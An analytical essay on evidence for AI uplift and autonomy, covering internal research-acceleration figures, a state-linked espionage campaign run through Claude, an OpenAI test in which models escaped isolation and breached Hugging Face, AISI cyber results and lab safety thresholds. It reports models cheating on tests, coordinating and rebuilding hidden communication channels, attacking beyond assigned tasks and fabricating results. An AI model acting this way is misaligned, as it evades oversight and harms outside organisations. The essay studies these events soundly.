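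OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' requests, excluding uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Successes that involved intervention don't show what the agent would have achieved alone.

As evidence of uplift, OpenAI reports that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments. It warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures, and that its computing power grew over the same period. It still says the findings fit a widespread impression inside the company that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. That impression may be right, but the developers in METR's study also thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

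Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for outside evidence in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. By these estimates, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of working days. This is closer to a measure of uplift, but the estimates of unaided work come from AI models, and a change that takes a long time to write may not be worth much.

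Ramez Naam's objection, that agents do far worse on real work than on benchmarks, is about autonomy. Naam put OpenAI's 80% horizon on its researchers' requests at about 16 minutes, which makes it hard to picture an AI intern that can be trusted with several days of work. But a researcher with many short tasks would still benefit a great deal from an agent that can't be left alone for a day. If the agent succeeds at 80% of tasks that take 15 minutes by hand, each request takes two minutes to write and check, and the researcher does the failed tasks by hand, the average time falls from 15 minutes to five.

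The press mostly followed the company's framing. OpenAI titled its post *Research acceleration*, and the headline of Fortune's report on it, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), presents the acceleration as a fact. The post gives good evidence that researchers use agents much more, but weaker evidence about how much faster research has become.

### What it means that Claude "leads" 26% of the work

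Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Many newspapers repeated the figure.

The figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3 Claude "collaborates", which according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* means doing "large chunks of work under close human direction". At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

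*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Claude made the ratings. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level. A model could overestimate or underestimate its own contribution, especially where the records don't show how much a person corrected the work. Anthropic could check this by having staff rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

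The 26% is evidence about autonomy, but it isn't a value of A, because it doesn't measure the share of attempts that succeed. It is closer to d in the delegation formula, the share of work that people hand over. It is also weak evidence about speed, since in the invented week above the agent led 80% of the tasks and output stayed the same.

Anthropic's history shows that the two measures can move separately. In February Claude led less than 1% of the work, yet that quarter the company's staff produced 5.8 times as much code per person as in earlier years. Even if that number greatly overstates the benefit, people seem to have gained a lot from AI while it led almost none of the work. A forecaster who expected no acceleration until Claude led a larger share would have predicted it too late.

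Several reports nevertheless treated the share as a measure of speed. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called it "the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up development of future models". The headline of Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also asks how fast AI development is accelerating, which can't be determined from the 26% figure. The article itself is more careful, explaining that people remain involved and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

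Anthropic encouraged the confusion with the title of its post. It presented the post as measuring the pace of AI development, but none of the three measurements tracks how fast the research is going. They cover the share of research that AI performs, how well people and software oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

On 12 September, five days before the index came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that calls for government regulation and asks the industry to support a broader slowdown. The later post connects the index to the essay. Anthropic presents its measurements as information the public needs while the world considers slowing down, and it expects the numbers to change if companies coordinate.

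The 26% figure would be a poor guide to whether such a slowdown was working. A company that halved its research could still have Claude lead 26% of what remained. Slowing down by requiring more human review might lower the share, while doing so by hiring fewer people might raise it. A government that wanted to check the pace would need to measure progress itself, for instance by how long the company takes to achieve a given improvement. The share of work Claude leads would be more useful for judging whether people still understand and control what the agents are building, another concern in the same debate.

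### An outside assessment in November

METR has since examined the question with extensive access to Anthropic, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November 2026. Reporting on the assessment, AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

To meet the April test, a doubling had to be attributable to AI. A doubling alone would not show that Anthropic had crossed its own line, because a company can also speed up by buying more computing power or hiring more people. Kwa estimated that computing power was tripling every year. In Greenblatt's formula, a C of 3 raises the pace by a factor of 1.64 without any help from AI. Researchers would then need to become only about 1.4 times as productive over the year to reach a doubling, and less than that if the company had also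 hired more of them. If the computing power available for research grew more slowly, AI would have to account for more of the change.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and share its main conclusions about risk. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

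## Cyberattacks by AI agents, cited for two different risks

An AI agent that is good at cyberattacks could carry them out for a criminal or cause damage that nobody asked for. Both have happened. In 2025, a group of spies used Anthropic's Claude to break into companies and government agencies. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Public statements often cite such events alongside a trend in the length of cyber tasks that agents complete alone. The trend is evidence of what agents can do, which matters for both risks, but it doesn't show who will use the agents or whether they will attack without being told to.

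### Spies who delegated to Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It spent the next ten days mapping the activity, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

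Human operators chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one stage that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

This is misuse in which the AI system did most of the work. The 80% to 90% is a share of the work, like the 26% of research that Claude "leads" at Anthropic, not a success rate. If "a handful" means three to six, the group got into 10% to 20% of its targets. That figure is closer to T than to A, because people made the main decisions and checked the results. They had to check because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as credentials that didn't work. Anthropic regards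 this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Nobody knows H, the share of the same organisations that the group would have entered without AI. A professional group might have managed as many intrusions with more staff, in which case AI gave it speed and scale but not a higher success rate. Anthropic also writes that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out large attacks of this kind. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because GTG-1002 had built its own software to coordinate many copies of Claude and knew enough to catch false results. Beginners might do much worse with the same model.

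Outsiders can check little of the report because it names no victims, doesn't explain how Anthropic identified the group as state-sponsored, and lists none of the technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own networks. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude, so its estimate of the AI's share of the work leaves out anything the group may have done with other tools.

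### An attack that nobody ordered

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. According to its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. The models escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The main driver was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

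There is some evidence that the incident is relevant to agents doing ordinary work, even though OpenAI had told the models to hack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, cites a timeline of the weeks before the attack. According to the primer, models in training that had received tasks that were accidentally impossible coordinated with one another and cheated, although nobody had told them to carry out cyber operations. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents had recreated their communication channel.

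Accounts differ on the attack's purpose. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to pass the test, and that OpenAI saw no malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In August, METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed more at learning how the test's scorer worked than at stealing the answers, and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. If METR is right, moving the answers out of reach would not remove the incentive to attack, because any test with a hidden scorer would create it.

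Critics mostly questioned how OpenAI handled its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security advisers say that OpenAI's report leaves open what standards and controls the industry should adopt.

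The independent review was also narrow in scope. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had formed in May, so outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of how it began. The same article reports that OpenAI considers the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

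### How fast the cyber horizon has grown

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates a time horizon for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software. The tasks in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* require models to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

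In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar acceleration in a separate study, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

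| Estimate | Period | Success level | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Not stated | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR's software tasks, as analysed by AISI | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either of AISI's trends implied. Projected from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the faster trend would have brought the horizon to eight hours in about August 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had succeeded every time on all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 had done so on five. AISI can't tell whether this was a single jump or a new, faster trend, because six long tasks are too few and none takes longer than 12 hours.

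The horizon also depends on how much text a model may read and write in each attempt. AISI sets the limit at 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) because without a limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. AISI's blog summarises two later findings, that raising such limits changes how fast the leading models appear to improve and that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Success by cheating may overstate a model's ability to do the intended task, so a doubling time such as 4.7 months is less exact than it looks.

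### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must take over in many steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step range, in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models began with access to them.

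In December 2026, the institute announced results on a much harder range, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

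Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which is still a very high A. But all the runs used one network, so they don't show how often the model would succeed against other networks. The five hours in Engadget's headline is the time of the fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

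AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Zero Energy ran automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. A setup error also gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for performance in a test, since a larger budget or better tools might improve the results. But the models could do worse against a real company, because the setup error and the absence of defenders made the test easier.

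Failure on the range isn't very reassuring either, because an A of zero on one hardened network is weak evidence of what a large group of agents can do to an ordinary one. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet an unreleased model of comparable scale was the main driver of the attack on Hugging Face. That model worked with many other agents against real systems that may have been easier to enter.

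### When autonomy evidence supports a misuse forecast

The 2025 biology forecast applied a time horizon for software to weapons research, which required assumptions about a different field and about laboratory work. A forecast of cyber misuse that starts from AISI's results doesn't need those assumptions, because the tests already cover the relevant field and an agent with a computer can do most of the work itself. If a person can get the agent and it complies, the delegation condition lets forecasters infer what the person can achieve with it from what the agent does alone.

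Many attackers can also tolerate failure. Someone with n possible victims and a chance p of breaking into each will succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

if the attempts are independent. With 30 targets, as in the espionage campaign, a p of 10% gives a 96% chance of at least one intrusion, and even a p of 2% gives 45%. Failed attempts on a computer cost little money and, unlike failed laboratory work, use up no materials. The formula is too generous to attackers when one failure ends the whole campaign, as an account ban might. It also doesn't help a spy who has to enter one particular ministry. For a criminal who will take money from any company, though, an unreliable agent can be good enough.

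Several obstacles could still keep a high A from becoming a high T.

AISI switched off the safeguards, so its results apply only to an agent that doesn't refuse. GTG-1002 used deception to get Claude to comply, and Claude kept working long enough for several intrusions before Anthropic detected the group. Safeguards have changed since 2025, and one campaign by professionals can't show how often beginners would get past them. A forecaster who multiplied A by an estimated chance of compliance would at least make the assumption about compliance explicit.

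**Access.** Developers can restrict their strongest models, but others later release comparable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed frontier models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Open-weight models' safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

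Zhang (2026) adds in a Tsinghua University master's project, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, that a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Access limits therefore delay misuse more than they prevent it. The release of GPT-6 Astra began in September 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects one during 2027.

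**Defenders.** Real organisations may notice an intrusion and stop it, as Haigh discusses in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a companion to AISI's results. Help Net Security reports Haigh's warning that the test doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team. Haigh still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. The espionage campaign provides some evidence from real networks. Most of its targets apparently kept the attackers out, but the attackers used a model from 2025.

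**Choosing targets and using stolen data.** The Zero Energy task ended once the model gained administrative control. A spy still has to know which organisation holds valuable information, and a thief has to turn stolen data into money without getting caught. In the espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved what to take, and they appear to have passed their access on to other teams. But Claude sorted stolen data by intelligence value, so agents can do part of this work.

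A commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security institute, suggests that attackers' remaining advantages will come from what people still add, such as niche skills, operations against physical equipment, or help from insiders. An experienced criminal group already has some of these, while a beginner with an agent may have none.

These obstacles affect how much misuse to expect and who will commit it, but A is still connected to misuse. AISI's evidence supports a forecast that capable groups will delegate more of their attacks to AI, and that poorly defended organisations will be at greater risk as similar open-weight models appear. An earlier NCSC assessment for the period to 2027 similarly forecasts that AI tools will "highly likely" give a wider range of states and other groups the means to break into networks. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that a beginner can already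 do what GTG-1002 did.

### What trials with people would add

AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy. Some cyber studies that involve people can look like uplift trials. Lyptus Research tested ten security professionals, but it used METR's time-horizon method, which does not measure T. RUSI cites a Stanford study in which an agentic system outperformed most human professionals at certain kinds of authorised hacking in real company networks. That result compares A with an expert's H and does not directly measure T.

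It can still support a conclusion about uplift, because under the delegation condition

$$T-H \gtrsim A-H$$

When an agent outperforms most professionals, most of them could improve their results by handing it the task. For beginners, whose H on Zero Energy is presumably close to zero, the possible uplift is nearly equal to A. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that is 74 percentage points even at the lower end of the range, if the agent complies.

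The virology study is a reason to expect less in practice. Its novices got a little under three-fifths of the gain they could have made by copying the better model's answers. If the same share of beginners delegated Zero Energy and everyone else failed, T would be about 43%. This is only an illustration, because giving an agent one instruction and waiting 15 hours is very different from comparing answers to a multiple-choice question.

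AISI could measure T by giving the same range to people with and without the models. It already has a value of A for that task. To have a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25%, it would need about 80 people in each group. Participants would have to be free to hand over the whole job to the models. Separate groups of beginners and professionals would show whether agents mainly bring in new attackers or make existing ones faster. AISI could then add human defenders and see how much T falls.

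Zhang argues that evaluators should describe the attacker they assume before they start testing. They assume a different attacker in automated tests, in tests by experts who try to make a model misbehave, and in trials with people, but often don't say which. Stating this would have helped readers of the Zero Energy results, for which AISI assumed an attacker who has a model without safeguards and already has partial access to the network.

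### How briefings join the trend to the incidents

CSIS defines the risks well. Its primer explains that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for example when it obediently helps a malicious user, and that a misaligned model is not necessarily dangerous. It recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model, which would measure T and H. Its biology section distinguishes help with writing a laboratory protocol from success in the laboratory.

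The cyber section is less careful. It reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models complete alone doubles every few months, and in the next sentence turns to recent autonomous attacks and companies' failures to address misalignment. A reader could easily take the trend as a measure of how fast incidents like the one at Hugging Face will multiply. AISI measured success on tasks it assigned, so the trend shows only that agents that attack unasked will be more capable. It doesn't measure how often agents attack unasked, which could fall even as their abilities grow.

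CSIS also writes that AI can "replace skilled attackers". Autonomy results are relevant to that claim, but the section cites no comparison of attackers with and without a model, the kind of test the primer itself recommends. AISI had warned in the same post that its evidence doesn't show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

The primer gives a good reason to discuss the two risks together: it describes the Hugging Face incident as a case in which dangerous abilities and loss of control made each other worse. Weaker agents with the same tendencies would probably have done less damage. The incident is also evidence about misuse, because it showed that agents could compromise a real company, and a criminal with a similar model could direct them at another one. The espionage campaign is much weaker evidence about loss of control, since Claude was following the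 instructions of operators who had misrepresented their purpose.

Anthropic made a similar connection when it announced the espionage campaign. It had recently argued that AI had become useful for real cyber operations, citing evaluations in which cyber abilities doubled in six months. It presented the campaign as an example of how quickly those abilities had developed in practice. The evaluations and the campaign both concern cyber operations, and the campaign shows that at least one group could delegate such work to AI. But a single campaign can't confirm a doubling time, and part of the change may have come from the group's own software.

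News coverage of Zero Energy distinguished the risks less carefully. The Jakarta Post followed the results with a sentence about recent "AI-assisted" attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. "AI-assisted" could describe a person who asked a chatbot for help with one email or a group that delegated nearly everything to AI. Engadget mentioned recent hacks and outages and imagined that readers might wonder whether "AI attacks, or even rogue AI" connected them, but the test doesn't show who caused those incidents.

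### Which safeguards address which event

The confusion matters because a measure that would have hindered GTG-1002 might have done nothing for Hugging Face.

| Safeguard | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting who may use the model | Could have excluded or slowed the group | No effect, because OpenAI was running the agents itself |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | The operators got past it by deception | Nobody had requested the attack |
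| Isolating agents from other systems | Little use against operators who wanted the agents to reach other networks | Would have prevented the attack if the isolation had held |
| Monitoring what agents do | Led to detection and account bans | Could have stopped the attack earlier |

Monitoring is useful in both cases because harmful activity can look similar whether or not a person ordered it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails in OpenAI's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company was not applying them to its own research. Its planned remedies include tighter network protections, confined execution, monitoring of models' written reasoning as they work, changes to training, and a central process for responding to incidents.

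Restricting public access to AI models in response to the Hugging Face incident could fail to address the source of the problem, because the main model involved had never been on sale. A company might run more powerful agents internally while keeping them from the public, which makes containment more important. Conversely, perfect isolation of OpenAI's test systems would not have stopped a spy with a paid account at Anthropic.

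To judge whether controls on agents are sufficient, officials also need evidence on what agents do without instructions, which AISI has begun to collect. AISI reports that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks outside its assigned task more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates measure how the models behaved, which nobody could have worked out from their results on Zero Energy.

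An incident at AISI shows the limits of access controls. AISI is a government institute with privileged access to models for safety testing, and about as trustworthy a user as a developer could choose. Yet during one of its routine cyber evaluations in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

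## Safety thresholds and laws that join or separate the two

AI companies decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. They publish these capability thresholds in safety policies, an idea that METR introduced in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such a policy. California, New York and the European Union have adopted comparable definitions. Some of these texts cover help that an AI system gives a person, others cover what the system does alone, and in a few either one counts.

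### OpenAI's biological threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk, while a Critical one creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI writes that thresholds describe what a system might "help someone do" or "do on its own", so the framework deliberately combines uplift and autonomy in its thresholds.

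The High threshold for biology concerns only uplift. A model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. H is therefore the success rate of people without chatbots, and a trial would have to keep the control group from using AI, as Active Site largely did. The measured uplift includes whatever earlier models contributed, so it doesn't show how much a new model adds to the ones already on sale.

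A model can reach the Critical level in either of two ways. It can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", which concerns T − H for experts. Or, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention", which concerns A.

Because the threshold joins its two conditions with "or", an announcement that a model is Critical doesn't show whether it helps experts, works alone, or does both. A minister might respond by monitoring trained biologists when the problem was an automated laboratory. An announcement that a model is below the threshold is more informative, because it means the model meets neither condition. It also requires more evidence, since a trial in which experts gained nothing would not test whether the model can work alone.

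The two conditions also cover different weapons. Help to an expert counts only if the threat is novel, while autonomous production also counts for known regulated agents. A model that helped a novice make a known agent would be High, but it would be Critical if it could make that agent alone. OpenAI's stated rationale covers only the spread of the ability to create novel threats, so it doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a fully automated system would remove the need for any skill.

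The condition a model meets affects which safeguards can work. OpenAI considers malicious users separately from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer didn't intend. It accepts a model's inability to carry out tasks autonomously as one argument against harm from misalignment. That argument could still hold for a model that only advises experts, but it fails for one that completes the cycle alone.

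### Cyberattacks and self-improvement

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks also contains an "or", but both conditions describe autonomous work. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". The goal could come from a criminal or from a company's own tester, so the threshold covers ability that matters for both misuse and harm from the system's own conduct.

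To reach the High level, a model must remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, describes nearly the same ability as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", and so treats automation as a form of uplift. The delegation condition supports that reading when a small organisation can get the agent and the agent does what it is asked.

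The same document is less consistent about biology. OpenAI writes that it measures models against "uplift metrics", but its highest tier includes a model that completes the cycle without people, which a comparison of people with and without AI can't measure.

OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if its effect equals giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This is uplift for the company's staff. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI accepts as a sign of this either a superhuman research-scientist agent or AI that cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

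A fivefold pace of AI progress doesn't require full automation, because people with excellent AI tools might achieve it while still directing the work. But in Greenblatt's formula for the pace of progress, with computing power held constant, researchers would have to become about 19 times as productive, compared with about 3.5 times for Anthropic's test of a doubled pace. At 19 times, people would probably have handed nearly all the work to AI, so a fivefold pace may be a reasonable sign of automation even though it doesn't measure automation directly.

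### What OpenAI announced about GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026) as the first model to meet the Critical cyber threshold. Only the second announcement reported a finding that Astra had the capability.

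OpenAI restated both conditions without specifying which one Astra had met. Its summary closely follows the condition on unknown flaws. OpenAI wrote that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can discover such flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them "without a person guiding each step". Most of the evidence also concerns that condition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and exploited two other flaws that nobody had reported.

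Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox isolating web content and ran commands on the computer once the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

These are strong results, but a browser and an operating system are a small sample of the "many" critical systems in the definition. "Without a person guiding each step" is also looser than "without human intervention", since a person could have guided some steps. OpenAI did not describe a test in which the model had to carry out a complete attack given only a goal. AISI's later Zero Energy test, in which GPT-6 Astra took over a whole simulated network, is more relevant to that condition.

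Whichever condition Astra met, the designation is about autonomy. The experts were judging the model's work, so their involvement didn't make the assessment an uplift trial. OpenAI gave no comparison of attackers with and without Astra, and the designation doesn't show how much a beginner would gain from using it.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk". The "critical" threshold measures capability, and OpenAI maintained that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Readers of the Axios sentence could easily conclude that OpenAI had released a model it considered critically risky.

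OpenAI reported separate evidence on harm from people misusing Astra and harm from Astra's own conduct. In tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. To test the models' own conduct, OpenAI gave both very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, and Astra never did.

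The conduct result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of opportunity to misbehave. In AISI's simulations, Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than Sol did. The two models rank differently in the two tests, so neither test alone shows which is safer to leave unattended.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published between the two Astra announcements, cites both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence on Astra, although Astra had no part in the incident. Citing both was reasonable because OpenAI was arguing for stronger monitoring, alignment and containment during training, and the need for these depends on both what agents do unasked and how much damage they could do. Together, the incident and the Astra findings would be weak evidence about how many criminals will misuse a released model.

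### Anthropic's thresholds

As of early 2026, Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons both concerned help to people. CB-1 covered significantly helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covered helping more capable groups make novel weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic judged in 2026 that its models had not crossed CB-2.

Neither threshold has a separate condition for an AI system that makes a weapon on its own. If a person asked for the weapon, the system would still count as having helped that person a great deal. If nobody asked, the definitions don't fit well, and Anthropic would have to address the danger through its separate work on misaligned models.

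Anthropic combined two separate thresholds for AI research into one. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, had one threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company and another for dramatically accelerating AI progress. The version that took effect in February 2026 has a single threshold for AI that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams.

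METR objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked acceleration before full automation. The objection shows the difficulty with this wording, because a company that argues only that its model can't replace researchers has addressed just one of the two conditions joined by "or".

### How Google DeepMind dropped its cyber autonomy level

Google DeepMind originally kept evidence of uplift and evidence of autonomy apart. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) had one cyber level for autonomy and another for helping amateurs. Version 2.0 (2025) kept both levels but redefined them. Version 3.0 (2025) removed the autonomy level, and version 3.1 (2026) also omits it.

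| Version | Cyber autonomy | Help with cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations | Enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Drastically cuts the cost of whole attacks on such organisations, for example through full automation | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold |
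| 3.0, September 2025 | No such level | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | No such level | Same as 3.0 |

Version 2.0 had already weakened the distinction between uplift and autonomy. It defined cyber autonomy in terms of lowering the attacker's costs, so full automation became just one way to meet the definition.

Google DeepMind gave no specific reason for removing the autonomy level. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest measures. That may explain the change, because the level concerned attacks on poorly defended organisations, which people with little expertise could already carry out. But thousands of cheap attacks on such organisations could add up to severe harm.

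An evaluator can still count automation as uplift, since an attacker gains from an agent that does the work. But Google DeepMind's cyber level now falls entirely under misuse, and the company requires deployment safeguards for misuse levels only when it releases a model externally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. At Google DeepMind, a model that might behave like that would come under the misalignment rules, which cover high-risk internal use. Those rules apply once a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that the company can't rule out its significantly undermining human control. If a model reached the cyber level but not the stealth level, the framework would therefore require no extra deployment safeguards inside the company.

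OpenAI's rules avoid that gap for hacking, because a model that reaches High in cyber needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, points out that cyber is the only category with this requirement. A model that reached High only in biology would need safeguards against misuse before external release.

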